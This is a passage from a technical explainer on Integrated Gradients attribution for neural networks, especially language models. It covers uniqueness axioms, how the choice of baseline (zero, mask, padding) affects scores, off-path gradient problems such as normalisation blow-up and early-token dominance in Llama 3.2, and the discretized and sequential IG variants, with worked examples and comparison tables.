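One set of axioms requires a single monotone path, symmetry preservation and *affine scale invariance*, which means that a change of units doesn't affect the scores. For example, a temperature should get the same score in a model that takes Fahrenheit as in an equivalent one that takes Celsius. This closes the gap in the symmetry step. If every feature that changes is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they all have equal values at both ends, so symmetry forces them to move together. Undoing the rescaling leaves a straight line. The Shapley value also preserves symmetry and doesn't depend on units, so only the single-path requirement excludes it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say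 they consider a single path because it takes the least computation.

*Proportionality* allows averages over many paths, but it requires each score to be proportional to the feature's value when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. For F = (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), the output is 64, so the scores must be 16 and 48. The Shapley value gives 19 and 45. The rule suits investors who put money into a common fund, since their dollars are interchangeable. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that at first glance it makes more sense there than in machine learning.

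Another set of axioms uses *symmetric monotonicity*, which compares features across functions. If the slope of F for one feature is never greater than the slope of G for another, anywhere between baseline and input, then the feature in F can't have the higher score per unit of change in its value. For example, take F = x₁²x₂, with input (1, 1) and a baseline of zeros. Its slope for x₂ is x₁². The function G = x₁³/3 has the same slope for x₁, and because G depends only on x₁, that feature must receive G's whole increase of 1/3. So x₂ must also score 1/3 in F, which leaves 2/3 for x₁. IG gives these scores, while the Shapley value gives 1/2 each.

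The last set starts from products of powers, or *monomials*, and divides each one among its features in proportion to how many times each appears as a factor. In x₁²x₂, x₁ appears twice and x₂ once, so the shares are 2/3 and 1/3. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2), where IG gives x₁ 100/101 of the output and the Shapley value gives it half. They extend the rule to other smooth functions by requiring that, as polynomial approximations to a function improve, their scores approach the function's scores.

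| Distinctive assumption | Further assumptions | Functions covered |
|---|---|---|
| A single monotone path, symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance | Completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b), non-decreasing positivity | Smooth functions and ReLU networks |
| Proportionality | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance | Smooth functions and ReLU networks |
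| Symmetric monotonicity | Completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b), and either non-decreasing positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity for functions with kinks | Smooth functions and ReLU networks |
| The rule for monomials | Continuity under polynomial approximation | Smooth functions only |

For ReLU networks, all of this applies only where IG exists, which excludes paths that run along a kink. The monomial rule doesn't cover these networks directly, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that if you replace the ReLUs with smooth curves that approximate them more and more closely, the IG scores converge to those of the original network.

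The four proofs establish uniqueness, but they aren't independent evidence that IG's shares are the right ones. The monomial rule, for instance, is just IG's answer for products. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best attribution method is unlikely, since economists have proved that no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property. They treat the distinctive axioms as a guide to when IG is preferable.

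### What choosing by axioms can settle

*Interpretability: Integrated Gradients is a decent attribution method*, a forum post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues from axioms for using IG inside networks. Apollo wanted to measure how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next. The post adds a requirement about coordinates to completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance. A layer's values form a vector, and the choice of axes for describing it is largely arbitrary. If someone rotates the axes until one points along the vector, that axis should receive the whole score and the others nothing. IG meets this requirement with a zero baseline because its straight path stays on that axis, whereas a bent path leaves the axis and, for some functions, would give the others a score.

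This is a good reason to prefer the straight line where no set of axes is special. However, the first step of the proof sketch uses Friedman's theorem without assuming non-decreasing positivity, so it needs the same repair as the 2017 argument. Apollo Research also had a practical reason to use IG. With d features in each layer, measuring every pair by disabling features takes about d² runs of the network, whereas the number of backward passes IG needs grows only in proportion to d.

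The post acknowledges that people disagree about which axioms are common sense. One commenter rejected completeness outright, doubting that any sensible method could satisfy it. Apollo Research replied, without much confidence, that scores need some kind of normalisation to count as attributions at all. Apollo's own method of averaging scores over a dataset does not preserve completeness, and they found the result workable.

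Whether completeness is necessary depends on the purpose of the scores. A telephone company has to recover its costs, so the charges must add up, and once its customers accept a rule for dividing the bill, that rule settles what each of them owes. A network's scores can also be tested by removing or replacing a word and observing how the output changes. The axioms leave largely open whether the scores will match the results.

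Sensitivity (b) requires a score of 0 for a feature that never affects the output, but a feature that does affect it can also score 0. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), IG gives x₂ a score of 0, even though setting x₂ to 0 would reduce the output to 0. This doesn't violate sensitivity (a), which applies only when a single feature differs from the baseline. IG's score does match the effect of a smaller change, since lowering x₂ from 3 to 2 leaves the output the same. The Shapley value of 1/2 matches neither effect. To match the effect of removing each feature, the scores would have to be 1 and 1, which completeness rules out here as it does for x₁x₂.

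## How does the baseline change the scores?

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores at F(x) − F(x'), the model's output on the real input minus its output on the baseline. IG scores therefore always explain the difference between those two outputs. Changing the baseline changes the comparison, so the scores can change completely and still satisfy completeness.

### Why the sum needs a baseline

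*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that no method can make the scores add up to F(x) for every function if it also satisfies sensitivity (b), the rule that a feature that never affects the output scores 0. For example, if a network returns 5 for every input, no feature affects the output, so every score must be 0, yet the scores would have to sum to 5. A baseline removes the contradiction because the scores then have to sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Both outputs are 5 in this example, so the scores have to sum to 0, and they do.

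Taimeskhanov and Garreau also show that when the output depends on a single feature, every method that satisfies completeness and sensitivity (b) gives that feature the score f(x) − f(x'), where x' is the baseline. For a given function and input, the score therefore depends only on the baseline. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, the score is 9 with a baseline of 0, 0 with a baseline of −3, and −16 with a baseline of 5.

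### One input, four baselines

With two features, the baseline also affects how the total is split. Take F = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) again, with baseline (a, b). The slope of F with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages (1 + b)/2 along the straight line. Since x₁ changes by 1 − a, its score is (1 − a)(1 + b)/2. By the same reasoning, x₂ scores (1 − b)(1 + a)/2.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum | F(x) − F(x') |
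|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The function and the input are the same in every row, and the scores always add up exactly to the change in output from the baseline. With the baseline (0, 1), x₂ already has its input value, so the scores reflect only the effect of raising x₁ from 0 to 1. With (−1, −1), the output falls from 1 to 0 halfway along the path and then rises back to 1. These changes cancel, so both features score 0, even though setting either one back to −1 on its own would change the output from 1 to −1.

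The Shapley value gives the same scores as IG in all four rows, so the problem isn't specific to IG. Each row is correct, but "x₁ contributed 1/2" is an incomplete statement without the baseline.

The middle two rows show that if the baseline differs from a text in only one token, the scores for that token's dimensions add up to the whole difference in output, which is the token's removal effect. Sequential IG uses a baseline like this for each word in turn. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) tested it on short social media posts, where it took about 4.7 seconds per text, compared with 0.45 for ordinary IG. Two runs of the model would give the same removal effect without any integral. Because each word has its own baseline, the words' scores no longer have to sum to a single difference.

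### Features that match the baseline

A feature that equals its baseline value scores 0 however much the model relies on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale. With a black image as the baseline, IG doesn't highlight the black parts of the whale. A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour.

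They also imagine a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A patient with a blood sugar of 0 would be at extreme risk, but with an all-zero baseline, blood sugar would score 0. In one sense this is how a baseline should work, because its values stand for missing features, and a missing feature deserves no credit. But this model also treats a blood sugar of 0 as a sign of extreme risk.

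Sturmfels and colleagues consider several replacements for the black image, each with a drawback:

- The image furthest from the input in pixel values never matches it, but it contains a lot of information about the original.
- A blurred copy gives little credit to smooth areas, because blurring barely changes them.
- Random noise will match a few pixels by chance.

An all-zero baseline is unlikely to match a real token's embedding, but a special token's embedding can match a token in the input. If someone asks BERT to fill in a blank marked with a mask token and uses the mask embedding as the baseline, the blank scores 0 because its embedding is the same as the baseline.

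Some analysts deliberately give certain tokens a score of zero by keeping them the same in the baseline as in the input. Sundararajan and colleagues did this with the start and end markers in their translation experiment, and Aghababaei and colleagues did it with their model's start, separator and padding tokens. The full difference in the model's output between the input and the baseline is then divided among the words, which makes the result easier to read. But the zeros come from the choice of baseline, so they don't show that the model ignores those tokens.

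The rule also causes difficulties inside a network. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, used IG to measure how much each token contributes to another token's vector within a layer of BERT. In one version, the baseline for every token was the vector of the token receiving the contributions, so that token's contribution to itself was always 0. They instead estimated this contribution from zero-baseline scores or attention weights. They then rescaled all the contributions to add up to the right total, even though one came from a different calculation.

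### What the total means

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x'), the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the baseline output is close to 0, so that the scores add up to approximately F(x) itself.

In the earlier example, the model gives the review "the film was dull" a 0.9 probability of being negative. If the baseline output were 0.85 instead of 0.1, the words' scores would sum to only 0.05, so a score of 0.03 for "dull" would be more than half the total. If the baseline output were 0.95, the scores would sum to −0.05. They would then account for a slight drop in the model's confidence from the baseline, even though the model is still confident that the review is negative.

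The same paper also describes a good baseline as one where the prediction is neutral. For an image classifier with 1,000 classes, this is nearly the same as a score near 0, because an evenly divided prediction gives each class a probability of 0.001. The two descriptions conflict for a classifier with two classes, where a neutral prediction is 0.5 for each. A baseline that gives "negative" a probability of 0.05 must give "positive" 0.95, so the two probabilities can't both be close to 0. One way to avoid the conflict is to explain the difference between the two logits, which is 0 exactly when the prediction is neutral.

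### Why a near-zero output isn't enough

A baseline can have an output of 0 and still be a poor reference. Sundararajan and colleagues describe an image of a microscope, altered slightly so that its score for "elephant" is 0. If this image were the baseline for a picture of an elephant, the attributions could reflect features of the microscope image. They therefore add that a baseline should convey a complete absence of signal, so that the attributions reflect only features of the input. Both a black image and random noise meet this condition, though the researchers found that black may show edges more cleanly.

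"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends the all-zero embedding as the baseline for text. As the paper acknowledges, this isn't a valid input because no token has that embedding, whereas the black image used as a baseline for vision models is a possible photograph. The paper's reason for the choice is that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a vector of length 0 is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

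This observation describes a tendency in embeddings and may not hold for every model. It is less convincing for a network that rescales its vectors to a standard length early on, because a short embedding can then have as much effect as a long one. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, object that replacing a token with zeros assumes the zero vector carries no information. Their own method masks tokens instead of integrating gradients, and it learns the replacement vector. Training adjusts this vector to stand in for as many tokens as possible while keeping the model's output nearly the same.

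### Choosing a baseline for text

A text baseline usually replaces every token with the same vector, so a ten-token sentence becomes ten copies of that vector. Analysts can choose from several vectors.

| Vector | What it is | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | No token has this embedding |
| Padding | The embedding of the filler token that brings texts to equal length | Training may have given it an effect on the output |
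| Mask | The embedding of the token that hides words during the training of models like BERT | Many models, including GPT, have no mask token |
| Unknown word | The embedding of the token that stands for anything outside the vocabulary | It signals an unfamiliar word, which differs from no word |
| Average | The mean of all the embeddings in the vocabulary | No token need have this embedding either |

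*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) compares the mask and padding vectors by measuring the model's output on baselines of different lengths.

| Baseline vector | Output at 1 token | At 10 tokens | At 25 tokens | At 50 tokens | At 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

At 25 tokens or more, the model's output for the mask is much closer to 0, and Sinha Roy and Kundu recommend the mask for models that have a mask token. For other models, they suggest the zero or padding vector, although they give no measurements for the zero vector. Neither vector they measured gives an output close to 0 for a single token, so the mask's advantage depends on the length of the text. They don't name the model or the kind of output. Some of the figures are above 1, so they can't be probabilities,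 and it is hard to judge how small 0.05 is without knowing the usual range.

Aghababaei and colleagues reached a different conclusion with BERTAgent, a model built on RoBERTa that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the capacity to set and pursue goals. Its ratings can be positive or negative, with 0 as neutral. They compared the zero, mask, padding and average vectors as baselines on about 4,700 texts from four collections.

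The zero vector gave the output closest to 0 at almost every text length. Padding and the average did better only for some texts of 10 to 20 tokens. Aghababaei and colleagues also tested the scores by measuring how the output changed when they removed the highest-scoring words and when they kept only those words. Zero, padding and the average performed about equally well, while the mask was slightly but consistently worse.

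The baselines ranked differently on the completeness gap as a share of the true difference. The mask had the smallest gap, with zero close behind, and padding and the average had the largest. So the mask gave the most accurate sums, but its scores were the worst at identifying the words that mattered in the removal tests. They chose zero because it was among the best on every measure.

The two studies conflict less than their recommendations suggest. Sinha Roy and Kundu found that the mask baseline gave outputs closer to 0 than padding did, but a zero baseline could still be better than both. Neither study tried the unknown-word vector.

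Differences between the models probably matter too. Sinha Roy and Kundu tested their method on BERT and DistilBERT models that classify sentiment or answer questions, while BERTAgent produces a rating. These models have a mask embedding from pretraining, but the texts used to adapt them to a task need not contain any masks. A row of masks is therefore not guaranteed to produce an output near 0, and the output could easily vary from model to model.

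The evidence that the mask improves explanations is also indirect. Sinha Roy and Kundu compared their whole method with others that follow a different path, so their results don't isolate the effect of the baseline. In some of their tests, they replaced the highest-scoring tokens with masks. The mask therefore represented absence in both the explanation and the test, which may have favoured it as a baseline.

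For a particular text, an analyst can run the model once on a candidate baseline of the same length to see what it outputs. Repeating the attribution with a second baseline shows whether the top-ranked words depend on the choice of baseline.

### Averaging over many baselines

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) introduced expected gradients, which averages IG scores over many baselines drawn from the training data instead of relying on a single one. A black pixel then gets credit for its difference from the baseline images in which that pixel isn't black.

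Averaging also changes the total. Taking the average of both sides of the completeness equation over the baselines gives

Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) = F(x) − average of F(x')

where EGᵢ is the expected-gradients score of feature i. The scores explain why the output for this input differs from the model's average output over the baselines. Erion and colleagues describe completeness more loosely, as the scores summing to the output for the sample, which is true only if that average is 0.

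Completeness still holds when scores are averaged over the four baselines for x₁x₂. With equal weights, x₁'s average score is (1/2 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 3/8, and so is x₂'s, for a total of 3/4. The output is 1 at the input and averages 1/4 over the baselines, so the difference is also 3/4. But the averages don't show that x₁'s score ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the baseline.

Evaluating a full integral for every baseline would take a lot of computation. Expected gradients instead draws a random baseline and a random point on the line from it to the input, multiplies the slope there by xᵢ − x'ᵢ, and averages many such draws. The sum of the scores is exact on average, but any finite number of draws leaves some error.

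Erion and colleagues wanted scores that took little enough computation to use while training a model, and found that one draw per example at each training step was enough. They also compared expected gradients with IG on 18 benchmark measures using synthetic data. Expected gradients did better on 17, though usually by a small margin. On one typical measure, where higher is better, expected gradients scored 3.73, IG 3.67 and the plain gradient 0.10.

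Averaging over baselines still requires choosing which ones to include. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether averaging only postpones the problem, since a distribution of baselines makes assumptions about missing features just as a single baseline does. It also requires deciding how much each baseline should count. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticises expected gradients for treating all baselines as equally relevant, and proposes weights that depend on the input. Completeness can't show which weights are best, because with any weights that add up to 1, the scores still add up to exactly F(x) minus the weighted average of the baseline outputs.

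Sentences are harder to use as baselines than images. Pixels in the same position of two images are at least comparable, but the third token of one sentence has no particular relation to the third token of another. Sentences also differ in length, so the analyst has to cut or pad the baselines to match the input.

### Training a model to recognise absence

All of these baselines are meant to be vectors that an existing model will treat as missing information. Madsen and colleagues argue that the model should instead learn such a vector in training. Their Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to reconstruct texts in which mask tokens have replaced some of the words. The share of masked words varies at random between none and all in each block of text. They argue that through this training the mask comes to represent "no information at this position", which makes it a meaningful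 baseline for IG.

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they learn to predict each token from the ones before it. Madsen and colleagues point out that this training normally doesn't include masks for absent words. These models have never learned to treat zero vectors or padding as absent words either, so their output at such a baseline may depend on how they happen to react to an unfamiliar input. Completeness still holds, because it doesn't require the baseline to have any particular meaning.

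On this argument, having a mask token isn't enough to give a model a good baseline. BERT's pretraining hides only a minority of the words in each text, so a text made entirely of masks is unusual even for BERT. Adapting BERT to a task without masks moves the model further from the training that gave the token its meaning. This may have contributed to the mask's weaker results on BERTAgent.

An analyst could add masks while fine-tuning an existing model, an approach Madsen and colleagues credit to earlier work. The scores would then explain the fine-tuned model, which may not behave exactly like the original. For Steerling-8B, masking replaces whole tokens, so training covers the two ends of the IG path but not the blends of mask and word between them. This conflicts with a description of the entire path as running through states the model met in training.

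## What happens between the baseline and the real sentence?

IG computes nearly all its gradients at points between the baseline and the real input. With an all-zero baseline, the point at α = 0.3 is the whole sentence with every embedding shrunk to 30% of its length. With a mask baseline, the same point blends each token's embedding with the mask's, such as 30% "dull" and 70% mask. No text produces either kind of input, because each token has a single fixed embedding. These inputs are off-distribution, so training did not directly shape how the model responds to them.

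Sundararajan and colleagues worried that the Shapley value relies on inputs unfamiliar to the model. For text, this concern applies at least as strongly to IG, because the Shapley value only keeps or removes whole words, while IG replaces each word with an embedding between the baseline's and its own, which doesn't correspond to any word.

### Behaviour that cancels in the total

Suppose x₁ and x₂ stand for two words, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Compare two models:

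F = x₁ + x₂

G = x₁ + x₂ + 6x₁(1 − x₁)x₂

The extra term in G is 0 whenever x₁ is 0 or 1, so the two models agree on every real text. But on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the extra term rises to 0.89 and returns to 0. Its slope along that line averages −1 in x₁ and 1 in x₂, so IG gives the words scores of 1 and 1 in F, but 0 and 2 in G.

Both pairs add up to 2 because the total depends only on the two ends of the path. The rise and fall in the middle cancels out in the total, but it moves all the credit to one word. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because it only requires equal attributions for functions that agree on every input, including points such as (0.5, 0.5), where F and G differ.

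### Early tokens in Llama 3.2

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) examines how gradients change along the path in Llama 3.2, using a sentence for which the model predicted the word "liberal". The plain gradient at the real input showed "Columbia" as the main influence. IG with an all-zero baseline gave much more weight to tokens near the start of the text and obscured "Columbia".

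In plots of the length of each token's gradient at several values of α, the gradients near α = 0.01 were largest for the earliest tokens and fell roughly exponentially with position. At intermediate values, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. Near α = 1, the pattern matched the plain gradient, as it must. The gradients close to the baseline were also large overall, so they dominated the average that IG computes.

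Liu and colleagues blame the attention sink. Attention is how a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes information between tokens. Each position takes a weighted average of vectors from the positions it can see. Language models tend to give the first token a large share of the weight, which makes it the sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that this keeps the model from mixing the tokens' information too much. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) gives a structural reason. In most language models each position sees only itself and earlier positions, so every later token can draw on the first one, but the first token gets no information from the others through attention.

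On real text, the first token can receive a large share of attention but have little influence. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors, which carry the information that attention passes on, are much shorter than those of other tokens.

Early tokens could also dominate without a sink. Suppose each position averages itself and all earlier positions. After two layers of this, the last position in a four-token sentence is 52% the first token, 27% the second, 15% the third and 6% the fourth. The plots of where the gradients fall don't separate a learned sink from this effect of position.

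The "Columbia" example is also limited as evidence against IG. It is one sentence, and the case for "Columbia" rests on what a person would expect to matter, which is a test of plausibility. Liu and colleagues also score each token by the length of its vector of IG scores instead of their sum. Length ignores signs, so dimension scores of 5 and −5 give a token a score of 7.1 even though they add nothing to the total. Summing the dimensions could give the early tokens much smaller scores.

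### Why gradients could grow near zero

One possible reason the gradients are so large near the baseline is that the model normalises its internal vectors to a standard length. This explanation comes from a short calculation, not from Liu and colleagues' paper, which doesn't derive the cause.

Assume that a model normalises every embedding first and uses only the result. Its output then depends on the direction of each embedding but not on its length. Shrinking a vector doesn't change its direction, so with a zero baseline

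F(αx) = F(x) for every α above 0

A vector of zeros has no direction, so the output there is whatever the software returns. The output jumps at the baseline and stays constant along the rest of the line.

Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives the slope at each point of the line:

slope of F at αx = (1/α) × slope of F at x

The same small nudge turns a short vector through a larger angle than a long one, which is why the slope grows near zero. With m steps, and the slope taken at the end of each, the computed score becomes

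IGᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

The last factor is the same for every feature, so IG ranks the features in the same order as gradient times input. With 20 steps the factor is 3.6, and the five points nearest the baseline account for 63% of it.

The computed scores also sum to 0. Gradient times input, summed over all features, is the rate at which F changes as the whole input is scaled up, and here that rate is 0. Scaling a single token's embedding doesn't change the output either, so each token's summed score is 0, however much the token matters.

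For example, suppose a token has two dimensions and F = x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²), with F = 0 at the baseline. At (3, 4) the output is 0.6, but gradient times input gives 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to 0. The last column of the table shows the sum when the model adds a small constant to the normalisation, as real models do.

| Steps | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum | F(x) − F(x') | Sum with the constant |
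|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.38 | −1.38 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 2.41 | −2.41 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.87 | −2.87 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.57 |

Without the constant, F isn't continuous at 0, so the completeness theorem doesn't apply. The exact integral doesn't exist, and the scores grow without limit as the number of steps increases. The ranking doesn't reveal this problem, because it is the same for any number of steps. The completeness check does, because the gap equals the entire difference in output however many steps are used.

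### Where real models differ from this

Normalisation layers add a small constant, ε, to avoid dividing by zero. In the example, F becomes x₁/√(x₁² + x₂² + ε), and the last column uses ε = 0.0025. F is now continuous and completeness holds, but almost all of the change in output happens very close to the baseline, so the sum computed with 20 steps misses 95% of that change.

Even the exact scores are then hard to interpret, because they depend heavily on the constant ε, which has almost no effect on the output for real text. The scores are 2.25 and −1.65, which sum to 0.6. Making ε a hundred times smaller changes them to 3.13 and −2.53, but changes the output on the real input by less than 0.0001.

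Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved a related result for a single normalisation layer. They summed gradient times input over the values entering the layer and over those leaving it. The first sum equals the second multiplied by ε/(ε + variance), where the variance is that of the entering values. This factor is close to 0 when the variance is much larger than ε. If the IG path shrinks those values towards zero, their variance shrinks in proportion to α², so the factor approaches 1 near the baseline. Ali and colleagues prevent the first sum from shrinking relative to the second by treating the layer's divisor as a constant when they compute gradients.

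Llama also departs from the assumption because each of its blocks reads a normalised copy of a vector but adds its result to the original, so the original length still matters. A very short embedding is small compared with what the first block adds to it. This may be why the simplified model doesn't fully match Liu and colleagues' plots. That model predicts larger gradients near zero, but with the same pattern across tokens at every α, whereas the pattern in Llama changed along the path. Normalisation could help explain the size of the gradients, but not why they fall on early tokens.

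BERT comes closer to the assumption because it normalises the sum of its word and position vectors before the first layer and passes on only the result. But if the analyst shrinks only the word vectors, the position vectors keep their full length, so the direction of the sum changes along the path. With a mask baseline, the path generally doesn't pass through zero, so the argument doesn't apply.

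The assumption probably fits some models better than others. In Liu and colleagues' removal tests, IG and gradient times input performed almost identically on two Qwen2.5 models but differed clearly on the larger Llama 3.2 model. Similar test results don't prove that the rankings were the same, though.

### Discretized IG: a path closer to real words

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, proposed bending the path so that it stays near real words. For each word in the text, the method starts from the word's embedding and works back towards a padding baseline:

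1. It looks up the current word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary and chooses one as an anchor. One version chooses the neighbour that needs the least adjustment in the next step, and another chooses the one with the most dimensions already between the current word and the baseline.
2. It adjusts the anchor so that every dimension lies between the current word and the baseline. Any dimension outside that range takes the current word's value, moved 1/m of the way to the baseline, where m is the number of points.
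3. It adds the adjusted vector to the path and repeats the search from the anchor.

Suppose the current word is (0.8, 0.4), the baseline is (0, 0), the anchor is (0.6, 0.5) and m is 10. The anchor's second value is higher than the word's, so it becomes 0.4 − 0.4/10 = 0.36, and the next point is (0.6, 0.36). To score each dimension, the method multiplies the slope at each point by the distance to the next point and adds the results.

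The points in Sanyal and Ren's method are closer to real words than those in IG, but most still aren't words. For DistilBERT on SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the average distance to the nearest word was 0.227 with their method and 0.344 with IG. Sanyal and Ren reported that their method beat IG and three other gradient-based methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, although some of those methods did better on individual measures.

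The evidence is weaker that closeness to real words caused the improvement. One measure, log-odds, is the average change in the log probability of the predicted class after masking the top-scoring fifth of the words, so lower is better. Its correlation with distance from real words averaged only 0.32 and ranged from 1.00 to −0.68 across the nine combinations. Choosing anchors at random from the whole vocabulary also produced most of the gain for DistilBERT on IMDB film reviews. Log-odds there was −0.446 for IG, −0.834 with random anchors and −0.878 for the best version.

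Discretized IG satisfies completeness in principle because it approximates an integral along a path. In practice its steps are long, so the slope at one point may poorly predict how much the output changes before the next. Sanyal and Ren found that increasing m, the number of interpolation points, widened the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output, because it lengthens the path instead of adding points between the existing ones. They instead inserted the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring points. Three rounds of this cut the gap from 4.9% to 1.9%, while log-odds worsened slightly from −1.259 to −1.181.

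Those midpoints are themselves blends of vectors, which the method was meant to avoid. Some compromise is inevitable because any continuous path from one word to another has to leave the vocabulary. Here the average distance to the nearest word rose only slightly, from 0.227 to 0.233.

### Uniform Discretized IG: anchors near the straight line

Sinha Roy and Kundu objected that this search can wander far from both the word and the baseline, and can leave the points unevenly spaced. Their Uniform Discretized IG first marks evenly spaced points on the straight line from the mask to the word. It then looks for a real word near each point, chooses and adjusts it as Sanyal and Ren do, and inserts midpoints once. They compared the median completeness gaps of the two methods, as percentages of the true difference:

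| Model and data | Discretized IG | Uniform Discretized IG |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST2 | 33% | 25% |
| BERT, SST2 | 44% | 26% |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 30% | 20% |
| BERT, IMDB | 110% | 15% |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 35% | 31% |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 72% | 26% |
| BERT, start of the answer in SQuAD | 37% | 19% |
| BERT, end of the answer in SQuAD | 38% | 20% |

The newer method has smaller gaps throughout, but all of them are well above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended. The 33% for Discretized IG is far above the 4.9% that Sanyal and Ren reported for the same model and dataset, so its accuracy seems to depend heavily on the settings. Both methods satisfy completeness in theory, but these computed scores don't sum closely to the difference in output. Uniform Discretized IG also divides the word scores by their overall length at the end, so the final scores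 wouldn't sum to that difference even if the integral were exact.

Sinha Roy and Kundu found that their method outperformed IG and Discretized IG on nearly every measure, but their method changed the baseline as well as the path. Enguehard's *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) gives a reason to doubt that the path caused the improvement. With a padding baseline, Discretized IG had better log-odds than IG in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, but with a mask baseline, IG did better in all nine. Enguehard concludes that the discreteness of the vocabulary may matter less than Sanyal and Ren thought.

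However, the tests may have changed along with the baseline. Gradient times input uses no baseline, yet its results also differed between the two sets of tests, which suggests that the two sets replaced removed words with different tokens. Aghababaei and colleagues left Discretized IG out of their comparison because it was slow and hadn't consistently improved on IG for RoBERTa.

### Sequential IG: one word at a time

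Even a path made entirely of real words can pass through meaningless sentences if all the words change together. Enguehard's Sequential IG therefore changes one word at a time and leaves the others as they are. To score "dull" in "the film was dull", it uses the baseline "the film was [mask]" and integrates along the line from the mask to "dull". It repeats this for every word, adds up each word's dimension scores, and divides each total by the norm of the vector of totals.

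Before that last division, each summed score equals the word's removal effect, as with any baseline that differs from the text in only one token. The unchanged words score 0, so if x̄ⁱ is the sentence with only word i masked, completeness gives

Σⱼ SIGᵢⱼ(x) = F(x) − F(x̄ⁱ)

Here SIGᵢⱼ is the score of dimension j of word i. Enguehard gives the same equation as the method's own form of completeness. (The printed formula sums over i, but the explanation below it makes clear that the sum is over a word's dimensions.)

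The word's total score therefore doesn't depend on how the model behaves between the two ends. The blends of mask and word can only affect how that total divides among the word's dimensions. In the earlier example, Sequential IG gives both words a score of 1 in F and in G, since masking either word lowers the output by 1 in both models. BERT can also handle the inputs at both ends, because its pretraining masked individual words in this way.

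For BERT on SST2 with 50 steps, Enguehard measured a difference of 4.82 between the sum of Sequential IG's word scores and F(x) − F(x'), where x' is a sentence of masks. The difference for IG was 0.304. Adding steps can't remove Sequential IG's difference, because removal effects don't generally add up to the total. The final division preserves the ranking of words within a sentence but discards the units, so a score of 0.7 can correspond to a large effect in one sentence and a tiny one in another.

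Enguehard also describes a case meant to show that the method can score two identical words differently even when their roles are interchangeable. The equation rules this out, because if swapping the two positions never changes the output, masking either word gives the same result and their removal effects are equal.

With a mask baseline, Sequential IG had the best log-odds in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. This is less surprising because the test masks the highest-scoring words, and each word's score is the effect of masking that word alone. The results therefore support measuring the effect of removing a word more than they support integrating gradients. Such scores don't guarantee good results on the test, though, because masking several words together can have a different effect from masking each one separately.

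The integral also makes the method slow. Scoring 2,000 IMDB reviews for BERT took about five days on one graphics processor. Enguehard recommends fewer steps for long texts, and found that 10 steps per word still gave better log-odds than IG with 250 steps. At 10 steps per word, a 25-word sentence needs 250 gradient calculations, whereas measuring the removal effects directly would take 26 ordinary runs of the model.

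## How do dimension scores become a token score?

IG scores each embedding dimension separately, so the analyst has to combine a token's scores, often thousands of them, into a single token score. *Inseq* (2023), which presents a toolkit for explaining text generation, calls this "a fundamental but often overlooked step". Two common ways of combining the scores can rank the same tokens in opposite orders.

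### Adding the scores

The simplest token score is the sum of the scores for the token's dimensions:

Token scoreᵢ = Σₖ (xᵢₖ − x'ᵢₖ) × ḡᵢₖ

Here xᵢₖ is the value of dimension k in token i's embedding, x'ᵢₖ is its baseline value, and ḡᵢₖ is the average slope for that dimension along the path. The token score is the dot product of the token's average gradient and the change in its embedding, meaning that the two are multiplied dimension by dimension and the products are added. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) defines a token's IG score this way. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models through their attributions, combines gradient times input in the same way.

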